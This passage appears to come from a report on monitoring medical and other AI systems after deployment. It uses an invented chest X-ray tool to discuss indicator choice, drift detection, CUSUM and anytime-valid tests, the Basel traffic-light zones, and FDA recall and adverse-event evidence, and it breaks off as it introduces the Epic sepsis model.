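|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays from scanners with untested software | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 90 |
| Viewing time for unflagged X-rays | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 80 |
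| Daily number of flags | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 36 |
| Second reading of a tenth of unflagged X-rays | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 24 |
| Patients who return with an overlooked collapsed lung | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 20 |

The harm scores come from the earlier figures. A scanner update that cuts sensitivity by ten percentage points everywhere leaves about ten more patients undiagnosed each month, if radiologists catch 90% of the extra misses. Careless reading leaves 32 more patients undiagnosed each month.

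Suppose the provider builds in the version check described earlier, so that the tool withholds its result when the scanner's software is untested. An update is then unlikely to affect a diagnosis unnoticed, and the chance of change in the first row falls from 3 to 1. That row's score drops from 90 to 30, moving it from first place to third. A provider that can pay to track only one of the five should now choose viewing time.

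The method is crude, so a gap of ten points means very little. Viewing time would have come first from the start, with 120, if its separation score had been 3 instead of 2. Dividing by cost also favours cheap but poor indicators. The daily number of flags barely changes when the tool gets worse, yet it ranks above a second reading. The provider can prevent this by excluding any candidate that scores 1 for separation. It should also pay for at least one lagging indicator, even though these rank last, because the leading ones can't show whether patients are being harmed.

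Leveson would object to the second column. She argues that people estimate likelihoods badly, and that engineers often find after an accident that someone had identified the hazard but dismissed it as too unlikely. Boeing assumed that a type of battery failure on its 787 aircraft would occur once in 10 million flight hours, but it occurred twice in the first 52,000. She would ask only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime.

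That question is a good test for keeping a risk on the list, but it doesn't show which of five plausible failures to spend money on first. Leveson accepts that nobody can check an unlimited number of indicators. A sensible compromise is to use likelihood to decide how often to check an assumption, while keeping every plausible failure on the list. A low-ranked assumption might get a yearly review, which costs little.

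### How indicators mislead

Participants in the NIST workshops named the "streetlight effect" as a major problem. People search where data is easy to get, like someone who looks for lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. The daily number of flags is tempting because the provider already has it. HSE found that chemical companies usually had the data they needed, because they already collected it for other purposes. But AI monitors often don't have the correct answers they need to check the system's outputs.

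The best remedy is to write down the indicators before looking at the available data, and to pay for at least one that is hard to measure. This can be expensive. Giving a tenth of the month's unflagged X-rays a second reading means checking about 9,400 images, which at a minute each takes 157 hours, roughly a full-time job for one radiologist. It would find about one overlooked patient a month if radiologists are careful the first time, and about four if they catch only half of the tool's misses.

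Participants also mentioned Goodhart's law, under which a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. If radiologists learn that an average below 30 seconds causes trouble, they may leave X-rays open while they answer the phone. The indicator then looks healthy however well or badly they read the X-rays. People can also change the level that triggers an alarm. Leveson writes that before the 1984 gas disaster, Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, turned off the unit that cooled the stored chemical and raised the temperature alarm's threshold to match, which removed the chance of an early warning.

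A monitor can reduce the temptation by keeping the indicator out of pay and performance reviews, and by pairing it with one that is harder to fake, such as the second reading. Any change to an alarm level should need approval from someone who doesn't benefit from it. Denney and Pai add that if operators relax a safety measure, the monitor should keep counting failures against the original requirement. These measures make monitoring slower and more expensive, and managers lose a convenient target for their staff.

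Averages can hide a group of people for whom the system works badly. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that "safer than a human driver" is far too superficial a test of whether an automated vehicle is safe enough. A fleet could pass that test by having fewer motorway crashes, even if it hit more cyclists. Reporting results for the worst-affected group alongside the average makes such harm visible. HSE describes a traffic-light display in which a whole site turns red if any of its installations is red. Tracking groups separately causes more false alarms, because the monitor makes more comparisons and each small group supplies little data.

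Shen and colleagues ask what a monitor should log so that it can later check for unfair results in a group that nobody had thought of, such as people with a particular combination of characteristics. For example, the X-ray tool might do badly on very thin elderly women, and monthly totals by scanner would not show it. Logging more about each patient could help reveal such problems, but it raises privacy concerns.

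Rao and colleagues cite researchers who describe a trade-off between privacy and level of detail. If one hospital divides its 50 or so cases of collapsed lung a month by sex, five age bands and whether the patient had a chest drain, the 20 groups will average 2.5 patients each, which is so few that someone who knows the hospital might recognise a patient. Combining the data from all 20 hospitals raises the average to 50 patients per group.

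Hospitals could therefore answer the provider's questions with counts, as they do in the monthly totals, and a trusted intermediary could add them up before the provider sees them. This protects patients reasonably well and still lets the provider ask about a new group later. But every new question creates work for 20 hospitals, the provider can't check the underlying records, and a problem with a small group at one hospital may stay hidden. For a suspected serious harm, a closer study with patients' consent or another legal basis may be worth the extra effort.

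### Monitoring by risk level or by use

Workshop participants also asked whether monitoring should be "risk-based, or tailored to the use case", and NIST left the question open.

The case for choosing what to track by risk level is that money and attention are scarce. A regulator can set common minimum duties for each level, and providers can build standard tools to meet them. One participant complained that companies can't build a simple shared monitoring platform because metrics are calculated differently for every use.

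Others argue that monitoring should be tailored to each use because common indicators miss what matters. Rao and colleagues cite research that found monitoring measures work better in some sectors than in others. Leveson reports that industries have made little progress in decades of looking for a few general leading indicators, and suspects that effective general ones may not exist. For example, an X-ray tool and a program that ranks job applicants may both be high-risk, but the time users spend viewing unflagged images is a meaningful indicator only for the X-ray tool.

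Much of the dispute disappears if a system's risk level determines the monitoring budget, the frequency of checks and how quickly someone must hear about an alarm, while its use determines what to measure. The indicators then come from the path from cause to harm, which differs between uses. A conflict remains when a regulator prescribes a common list of indicators, because each provider has to spend part of its budget on measurements that may be of little use to it. A short list covering incidents, outages and version changes would limit that spending and still allow some comparison between products.

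A system's risk level can change with who uses it and how. One participant wanted to know who is actually using a system, such as children, doctors or people in elder care, because that "changes the stakes". If hospitals start using the X-ray tool to decide which patients a radiologist sees first, a missed case may wait for hours, even though the software and its sensitivity are the same. A monitor that sets the risk level once, at certification, would keep checking the tool only as often as before. How people use the system is therefore worth tracking too, for instance by asking each hospital once a year what it does when the tool flags an X-ray.

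## Telling a real change from chance

Indicators vary from month to month even when nothing has changed. If the invented X-ray tool still has a sensitivity of 92%, a hospital with 50 cases of collapsed lung a month can expect it to miss four. By chance alone, it will miss seven or more in about one month in ten. Someone who sees seven misses has to decide whether to investigate. A needless investigation wastes staff time and makes people take the next alarm less seriously, but ignoring a real fault harms patients.

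### Drift in inputs, outcomes and the relation between them

It helps to know what kind of change could be behind a figure:

- Inputs drift when the images change but a given image still means the same thing, for example because a hospital buys a scanner that produces brighter images. Statisticians call this covariate shift.
- Outcomes drift when the condition becomes more or less common but looks the same on an X-ray. This is label shift.
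- The relation drifts when the same image now calls for a different answer. Many people call this concept drift, though some use that term for all three.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that whether a shift is harmful should matter more to a monitor than its type, and that monitors should ignore harmless shifts.

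Outcome drift can change an indicator even when the tool itself has not changed. For example, if the share of X-rays that show a collapsed lung rises from 1% to 2%, the share of flags that are correct rises from 16% to 27%, even though sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

The same thing happens with mortgages. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, studied models that predict which borrowers will repay early, using 1.3 million loans from the US mortgage company Freddie Mac. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, and the monthly measure of how well a model ranks the loans changes too. Xu simulated each month using the real loans and number of early repayments, but kept the relation between score and repayment fixed. For a model retrained every year, the simulation reproduced 78% of the variance in the monthly measure from 2004 to 2015, and 70% from 2016 to 2025. The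 margins are wide (the lower ends are 57% and 48%), but a bank that rebuilt its model after every dip in the measure would probably have been reacting mostly to which loans it held and how many people repaid early. Xu therefore tracks the overall level of repayments separately from how informative the scores are, because a bank can adjust the level if only that is off, but has to review the model if the scores have become less informative.

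Inputs can also drift harmlessly. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, altered the numbers that two chest X-ray classifiers compute just before their final layer, choosing changes that left the outputs the same. A monitor of these internal numbers raised an alarm on all six changes, and a monitor of the outputs raised none. The researchers then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of these tests and the output monitor in 52%, but the internal monitor's readings did not help predict how much the classifiers' probability estimates got worse. The output monitor's readings predicted this better, but were poor at predicting how much the classifiers lost in their ability to separate sick from healthy patients. An alarm about inputs is therefore a reason to check accuracy,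 but not evidence that accuracy has fallen.

People are also bad at guessing which input changes matter. When Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits, shifting the digit sideways looked mildest to a human but hurt the network's performance the most.

Accuracy can fall without any visible change in the inputs. For example, under a new guideline, radiologists might start counting very small collapses that they used to call normal. This would add 100 cases a month across the 20 hospitals, of which the tool already flags 20. The tool would then find 940 of 1,100 cases, and its sensitivity would drop from 92% to 85%. The images and the tool's flags would be the same as before, so monitors could not detect the drop from inputs and outputs without also having the correct answers.

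### How many cases it takes to see a fall

A monitor who wants to detect a fall in sensitivity from 92% to 85% must first choose how often to be wrong. A common choice is a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of an alarm if the fall is real. The second figure is the test's power. The usual approximation for the number of true cases is

*n* = [1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²,

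where *p*₀ is the old sensitivity and *p*₁ the new one. The numbers 1.645 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With 0.92 and 0.85, *n* is about 114.

Only 1% of X-rays show a collapsed lung, so a monitor sampling at random needs about 11,400 X-rays to get 114 cases. One hospital takes 5,000 a month. Its radiologists would have to review every X-ray independently of the tool for more than two months, and they would still have a one in five chance of missing the fall if it were real.

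Smaller falls take many more cases to detect, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a fall from 92% to 90% takes about 1,200 cases, or two years at one hospital, so no single hospital can check in a reasonable time whether the tool still meets its certified 90%.

### What pooling gains and hides

The 20 hospitals together see 114 cases in three or four days. If a faulty update reduces sensitivity to 85% everywhere, pooling their results shortens the time needed to detect the drop from months to days. About eight patients would still be harmed by extra misses in those 114 cases, the same number as if all the cases came from one hospital. But a hospital working alone would learn only about its own eight, and by then each of the other 19 would have had about eight as well.

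Pooling works badly for a local fault. The earlier fall to 72% at one hospital lowered the average by only one point, to 91%, and detecting a change that small in the pooled figure takes about 4,700 cases, or almost five months. The 20-point fall would show up in the hospital's own figures after about 17 cases, or ten days.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found the same effect in a product built on a language model. When the quality of answers dropped slightly on one topic, separate monitors for each topic detected the drop, but a monitor that pooled all topics did not at any sample size tested. A sensible monitor for the X-ray tool would test both the pooled figure and each hospital's own.

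Running many separate tests produces false alarms. With 12 indicators at 20 hospitals, the monitor runs 240 tests a month. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the monitor should expect 12 false alarms a month when nothing is wrong, and staff who have to investigate them all will soon stop investigating alarms.

One remedy is to make each test stricter. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a month at 5%, each test can have only about a 0.02% chance of one. Detecting a fall from 92% to 85% then takes about 320 cases instead of 114, or more than six months at one hospital. A less demanding remedy is to respond to a first alarm only by repeating the test on the next month's data. Of 12 false alarms, fewer than one will usually recur. Real problems also have to trigger the alarm twice, which delays the response by a month and somewhat lowers the chance of detecting them. This makes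 it the wrong approach for indicators where a month's delay could kill someone.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

Monitors check the same indicator repeatedly, and each check can raise a false alarm. Twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% significance level give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any test designed for a single sample will eventually raise a false alarm on a stable model if monitors repeat it forever.

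Factories dealt with this problem long before AI developers did, using statistical process control, a set of tools that *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes as now common in healthcare and machine learning. The simplest tool is the control chart, which plots a figure over time with limits, often three standard deviations above and below its normal value. At a hospital with 50 cases a month, the limit for the X-ray tool would be ten misses. If the tool is working normally, it reaches ten about once in 176 months. If its sensitivity has fallen to 85%, it still reaches ten in only about one month in five, because the chart compares only the current month's misses with the limit.

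A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, remembers. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) traces the method to the statistician E. S. Page in 1954 and gives the usual formula:

*U*ᵢ = max(0, *U*ᵢ₋₁ + *X*ᵢ − μ₀ − *K*).

Here *X*ᵢ is this month's number of misses, μ₀ is the normal number and *K* is an allowance for chance. The monitor raises an alarm when the running total *U* reaches a level *H*. If a hospital uses μ₀ = 4, *K* = 2 and *H* = 5, each month the monitor adds the misses above six, or subtracts the shortfall, and never lets the total go below zero. Four months with 7, 8, 7 and 8 misses bring the total to 1, 3, 4 and 6, so the monitor raises an alarm in the fourth month, while the control chart would not have raised one in any of the four.

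With these settings, if the tool's performance has not changed, the CUSUM raises a false alarm about once in 256 months, less often than the control chart. Across 20 hospitals, that is roughly one false alarm a year. If sensitivity falls to 85%, the CUSUM takes 3.7 months on average to raise the alarm, and the control chart takes 4.8. These figures assume that each hospital has exactly 50 cases every month and finds out about every miss.

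Raising the alarm level *H* reduces false alarms but slows detection, though the delay can be small. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of clinical risk models, tested this in 48 runs, each with a change inserted halfway. When the researchers raised *H* from four to eight standard deviations, false alarms fell from 59 to 11, while the number of runs in which the CUSUM found the change fell only from 41 to 38. Among the runs in which it found the change, the median delay rose from zero to two monitoring periods. The method also suits medical imaging. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used a CUSUM to track the sensitivity of breast cancer detectors and reports few false alarms and short delays.

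### Tests that stay valid at any stopping time

Newer tests let the monitor check the results after each case and stop at any point. Statisticians call these tests "anytime-valid", and one way to understand them is as a bet.

The monitor of the X-ray tool starts with a stake of 1 and bets that sensitivity has fallen to 85%. Each missed case multiplies the stake by 0.15 / 0.08, or 1.875. Each case the tool finds multiplies it by 0.85 / 0.92, or about 0.924. If sensitivity is still 92%, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 1. With a fair bet, the chance that a stake of 1 ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting continues. A monitor who raises the alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. If sensitivity is 85% from the start, the stake reaches 20 after roughly 120 cases on average, so being free to check at any time adds little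 delay.

The test is slow to detect a decline if the tool works well at first. After 1,000 cases at 92%, the stake has typically shrunk to less than a billionth of its starting value, and winning it back takes more than 900 cases at 85%. The usual solution is to keep starting new tests. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a version that starts one at every step and stops when any of them raises an alarm. This replaces the guarantee that a false alarm will probably never happen with a weaker one, a minimum average time between false alarms, which is 20 months for monthly tests at the 5% level.

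Podkopaev and Ramdas applied this kind of test to monitoring deployed models. Their method doesn't require the monitor to guess the size of the fall. It computes an upper limit for the error rate from the test data and a lower limit for the average error rate in use. The lower limit is constructed to hold at all times simultaneously. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. A small, harmless rise in errors should therefore cause no alarm, even after years of data.

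Many companies have one language model, the "judge", grade another's answers. Li checked a judge for changes by having it regrade a fixed set of 200 items that people had already graded. An ordinary test at the 5% level, repeated after every new grade, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing changed, compared with 3% for the anytime-valid test. The anytime-valid test detected a large artificial change after a median of 120 items, but it was slower to detect small real changes, taking a median of 370 items for a stricter grading prompt and 498 for a slightly more lenient version of the judge.

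The guarantee holds only if the test's assumptions are met. Many of these tests assume that the order of the data carries no information, and Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, measured what happens when it does. They monitored a system that corrects forecasts of quantities such as electricity use and traffic. On artificial data that met the assumption, the monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On real data without inserted errors, it raised an alarm in all 135 runs, where the guarantee would allow about seven. Some of these alarms may have been correct, because real data can drift. But the monitor also raised an alarm in all 60 runs on artificial data without drift when its scores came from the forecasting system, which kept adapting. In one case, the system's response to the alarms made a brief forecasting error 12 times worse.

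Hospital data can break the assumption too. A patient with a collapsed lung may have an X-ray every day for a week, and if the tool misses the collapse on the first X-ray, it will probably miss it on the rest. Seven misses may then come from one patient. To avoid this, the monitor can count each patient once. Han and Qu also recommend testing the monitor on data in which nothing has changed. For the X-ray tool, that could mean replaying a stable earlier period in its original order and counting the false alarms.

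These methods partly answer the question of how often to monitor, which Rao and colleagues list as open. With an anytime-valid test, looking more often does not cause more false alarms. How quickly a change is detected then depends on the number of cases with a known answer.

### When correct answers are late or missing

A radiologist confirms the tool's correct flags the same day, but a missed case may come to light only when the patient returns weeks later. The tool therefore looks more accurate in recent months than it was. The monitor can avoid this error by judging each month on what was known after the same delay, for example three months after each X-ray.

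Some misses are found only if someone looks for them. For tools that report normal X-rays without a radiologist, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the images that the AI called normal. For the invented tool, a second reading of a tenth of unflagged X-rays would find about eight misses in a normal month and 15 if sensitivity fell to 85%. An alarm set at 14 or more misses would go off in about 3% of normal months, but in only 64% of months with the lower sensitivity, even if the second readers made no mistakes.

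Because true answers are expensive to obtain, researchers have tried to estimate performance without them. One approach uses the model's own confidence. If a classifier is right in 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence, its average confidence is a good estimate of its accuracy. But the monitor doesn't know whether the confidence figures remain reliable after the data change. Another approach assumes that only the mix of inputs or the frequency of the condition has changed, and reweights the old test results accordingly. Podkopaev and Ramdas call such assumptions unverifiable and often unrealistic. A third approach is to train another model to predict the first one's errors. Badea and colleagues tried this on their chest X-ray classifiers, and the added model explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in errors. All three approaches would miss the effect of the new guideline on small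 collapses, because nothing they measure would change.

A few true answers can make estimates of a system's error rate much more reliable. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines them with many answers from a second model. Suppose the error rate is 10% in 1,500 cases when measured against the second model's answers. In 100 further cases where the true answers are also known, it is 9% against the second model's answers and 12% against the true ones. The second model's answers underestimate the error rate by three points, so the corrected estimate is 13%. This method works however bad the second model is, although a better one gives a more precise estimate.

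Zhang and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier, with one true answer and 15 model-made ones at each step, while they gradually added noise to the images. The average error rate crossed the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for a monitor that used only the true answers. A monitor without any true answers never raised it. Adding the model-made answers shortened the delay by about a fifth, which is useful, but detection still depended mainly on the few true answers. In a similar test with a language model, false alarms stayed below the 15% target.

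The supposedly correct answers can also change. In Li's experiment, people's grades for the 200 fixed items never changed, so any shift in the judge's grades for those items had to come from the judge. After a stricter prompt made the judge harsher, the monitor correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly attributed it to the product in the other ten. Hospitals could do something similar by slipping old X-rays with an agreed diagnosis into radiologists' normal work. If radiologists now read those X-rays differently, an apparent fall in the tool's sensitivity may come from the radiologists.

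### When acting on a warning makes it look wrong

Some AI systems predict events that people then try to prevent. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients as likely to be readmitted within a month, and 60 of them would be if nobody intervened. Staff arrange early follow-up appointments for all 100 and prevent half of the readmissions, so only 30 patients are readmitted. The share of correct warnings then appears to be 30% instead of 60%, and it falls further as staff prevent more readmissions. If the provider retrains the model on these outcomes, the model may learn to rate such patients as low-risk.

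*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) analyses this problem for hospital readmissions. When clinicians tend to treat the patients the model flags, the measured share of warnings that are correct is too low, and the measured share of all-clears that are correct is too high. A monitor that ignores this can raise false alarms about a good model or miss a real decline.

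*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) proposes tracking untreated patients, whose outcomes nobody altered, and comparing those with the same predicted risk over time. Grouping them by risk matters because untreated patients mostly have a low predicted risk, so their overall average is a poor guide to the other patients. If the model gives a group of untreated patients a 20% risk, about 20% should have the event, however many others received treatment. A CUSUM then tracks departures from the predicted rate.

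The comparison is valid if either of two assumptions holds. The first is that, among patients with the same prediction and the same recorded characteristics, clinicians' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to who would have had the event. The second is that any bias from clinicians acting on unrecorded information, such as how ill a patient looks, stays constant. Neither assumption is safe while clinicians are still learning how far to trust a new model. If they start treating almost everyone it flags, too few untreated high-risk patients remain, and the method takes longer to detect a change. In real data from a calculator of the risk of nausea after surgery, the method raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic when the model was frozen, while a continually retrained version stayed accurate.

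Random assignment is the more reliable remedy. If chance decides which patients get the follow-up appointment, the untreated patients are comparable with the treated ones. Feng and colleagues include this option in their 2023 comparison. But when the predicted event is serious and preventable, random assignment would mean withholding help from people at high risk. A hospital could reasonably limit it to patients for whom doctors are unsure whether the appointment helps, or to weeks when there are too few appointments for everyone. In other cases, the hospital has to rely on the assumptions and check them, for instance by tracking how often clinicians follow the model's advice.

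The X-ray tool has a milder version of the problem, because flagging a collapsed lung doesn't change whether the patient has one. But a flagged patient is more likely to get a further scan that settles the diagnosis, so the hospital learns more about whether the tool's flags are correct than about the cases it misses.

### Consequences fixed in advance: the Basel test

Banks have a monitoring rule that ties a count directly to a consequence. A bank may use its own model to calculate how much capital it must hold against trading losses. The model estimates a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. *Internal models approach*, a standard from the Basel Committee, an international committee of bank supervisors, requires the bank to count "exceptions", the days in the past 250 on which its loss exceeded this estimate. A correct model should produce two or three exceptions.

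| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier | Chance with a correct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | 89.2% |
| Yellow (officially "amber") | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 10.8% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% |

A correct model therefore leaves the green zone about 11% of the time. The test also misses bad models. According to the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, if losses exceed a model's estimate on 3% of days, three times as often as they should, the model still stays in the green zone 12.8% of the time. If losses exceed the estimate on 2% of days, it stays there 43.9% of the time. No single limit would keep both errors low, so the committee chose three zones. In the yellow zone, the bank pays a surcharge that grows with each exception, and the supervisor should encourage the bank to present more information about its model.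 In the red zone, the surcharge is automatic, and the supervisor may forbid the model.

Monitors of AI systems could copy this structure more easily than the numbers. The X-ray tool normally misses 80 cases a month across all 20 hospitals. The provider, certifier and hospitals might agree that yellow starts at 95 misses and red at 115. A tool with 92% sensitivity would reach yellow by chance in about one month in 20 and red in fewer than one in 10,000. If its sensitivity fell to 85%, it would miss about 150 cases a month and reach red almost at once. In yellow, the provider could be required to explain the figure within two weeks and pay for extra second readings. In red, it could be required to hide the tool's results until radiologists have recorded their own findings, and the certificate could be reviewed. All three parties should agree on these rules before release, while none of them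 has a bad result to explain away.

Under the Basel rules, a day on which the bank can't calculate its loss or its estimate also counts as an exception, so the bank gains nothing from missing data. The bank must also document and explain every exception. Applying the first rule unchanged to the X-ray tool would be too harsh, because a single hospital that failed to report would add 50 misses and push all 20 hospitals into red. Treating only that hospital as yellow would still give it a reason to report.

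Banks have two advantages that most AI monitors lack. They learn the correct answer the next day, whereas a hospital may wait months. They also have a reason not to overestimate losses to avoid exceptions, because higher estimates raise their capital requirement. The X-ray tool's provider, however, could stay in the green zone by making the tool flag far more images, so the agreement needs a second set of zones for false flags.

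## What has happened with medical AI after approval

The yellow and red zones for the X-ray tool only work if someone counts its misses every month. Medicine is a good field for checking whether people do this kind of work, because it has more approved AI products than any other field and device makers have had to report injuries to regulators for decades. The US FDA had authorised more than 1,600 AI devices by early December 2026, according to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026). Public records show device recalls and reported injuries, but they rarely show how accurate a device is once hospitals use it.

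### What US law requires

Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, including 668 of the 691 cleared up to 2023, according to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. The manufacturer has to show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale, but it doesn't have to run a prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study. The earlier device may have qualified the same way. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) argue in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that gaps in evidence can therefore pass from one product to the next. High-risk devices and new kinds of device need their own evidence of safety and effectiveness.

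*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reporting rules. After clearance, a manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries involving its device, as well as any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. The usual deadline is 30 days, or five if the manufacturer has to act to prevent substantial harm to the public. The FDA collects the reports in a public database called MAUDE.

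The FDA can also order a manufacturer to collect and analyse data on a device already on sale, under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Coleman and Pencina (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, note that the agency considers this authority limited and lacks the resources to use it much more widely.

These rules don't require the maker of a diagnostic tool to keep measuring its sensitivity unless the FDA orders such a study or sets special conditions. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models included plans for surveillance after release. For the rest, a hospital would have no plan from the manufacturer to accept, so a full handover would hardly be possible.

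### Few devices come with evidence about patients

Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for clinical trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They followed trial links in the FDA's public summaries and searched for publications. They found registered trials for 34 devices (2.5%), published results for 12, and trials of patient-centred outcomes, such as death, serious illness or quality of life, for three. They describe all 34 trials as prospective, but their breakdown lists four as retrospective. In radiology, the X-ray tool's field, three of 1,059 devices had a registered trial.

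The count probably misses some trials. A manufacturer submits its summary at clearance, so the summary would not link to a trial that began later, and the researchers did not search systematically for unregistered studies. They also did not compare these devices with devices without AI, which often reach the market in the same way. And a tool can be accurate without a trial that proves it saves lives. The result is still a problem for monitors, who need a baseline. Only nine of the 34 trials reported results for any subgroup of patients, and 25 had 500 participants or fewer. A hospital that wants to know how a device performs in elderly women will usually find no published figure to compare with its own.

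### What recalls can show

Manufacturers recall a product, meaning they correct or remove it, after someone finds a fault in it. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some several times, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these, 109 were for errors in diagnosis or measurement.

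About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices, but this comparison exaggerates the difference because many of the AI devices had not been on sale long enough for a late recall. Allowing for time on the market, Lee and colleagues report that 3.4% of devices had a first recall in their first year, compared with about 1.6% a year in the next two years and 0.9% a year in the two after that. Faults therefore tend to come to light early, which supports monitoring a new device most closely in its first year.

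Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern among 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. Much of the difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for other features of the devices. They estimated that a typical device with no reported problems had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year if it had no study and a 3.7% chance if it had one, and the margins of error overlap almost entirely. A missing study may therefore be more a sign of a hasty manufacturer than a cause of recalls.

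Of the 43 recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' data, 22 had no matching adverse event report in MAUDE and no matching safety notice from the 18 European countries they searched. The researchers matched records by product and company name, so they may have missed some matches. But if the figure is roughly right, manufacturers learned of about half of the faults behind these recalls in some other way, perhaps from their own tests or from complaints too minor to report.

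Recall data are weak evidence about software that gets slightly worse. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. Software may fail less often, but a classifier's loss of accuracy is also harder to notice than an overheated part. Lee and colleagues also could not count software updates that manufacturers didn't label as recalls, so if a provider restored the X-ray tool's sensitivity in a routine update, the recall database might not record it.

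### What adverse event reports can show

Babic and colleagues examined the MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023 for 823 cleared AI devices. They found 943 reports, and fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of them. The corresponding share among devices without AI was about 85%. Most of the AI device reports concerned either a laboratory system that identifies microbes or a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app.

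The two products are not necessarily the worst. Their makers may report more diligently than others, or more people may use them, and the database doesn't record how often anyone uses a device. Some reports described users' mistakes, such as testing with expired strips. Both deaths in the data involved users of the glucose monitor, but neither report attributed the death to the device. Conversely, a platform for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but both said it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

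The reports also omit much of what an investigator would need. None included the location of the event, 32% lacked a date, and 73% lacked information on whether the person reporting was a health professional. Among reports on devices in general, 22% lacked a date and 43% lacked that information about the person reporting.

Better forms would not solve the main problem, which is that many AI failures are visible only across a group of patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, of whom only 30 have it. The device is clearly wrong about the group, but no single prediction is a malfunction, since each left a 20% chance that the patient was healthy. Doctors may also ignore a tool they find useless, and nobody files a report about that.

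The X-ray tool would have the same problem. Suppose hospitals report one in 50 of the collapsed lungs it misses. Its 80 misses in a normal month would lead to 1.6 reports on average, and if sensitivity fell to 82%, its 180 misses would lead to 3.6. But about one normal month in 13 would bring four or more reports by chance. A news story about AI errors could also double the number of reports without any change in the tool.

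### How much hospitals notice

ECRI, a US nonprofit that investigates problems with medical technology, surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

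These percentages are not error rates, because ECRI did not count how many outputs the respondents or their colleagues saw. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to answer. The survey covered much more than approved devices, and the tools respondents encountered most often were programs that write up notes from doctors' conversations with patients. ECRI published the results while inviting hospitals to send AI problems to its own reporting network, so it had an interest in showing a need for one. The most informative figure is the 35% who were unsure whether they had seen an error, because knowing about errors is part of these respondents' job.

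An October 2026 review, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals did some monitoring after introducing AI in 2024. Most of those hospitals did not check continuously for drift. Little research has examined whether such monitoring works. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review from July 2026, found that the strongest evidence from live use came from a few studies, mostly in rich countries and in technically advanced departments such as radiology.

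### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented failure of hospital AI in use involves a system that the FDA had not cleared. In 2018, Epic Systems, the largest US supplier of electronic patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from the data in their record. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs and can kill within days, so early treatment matters. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

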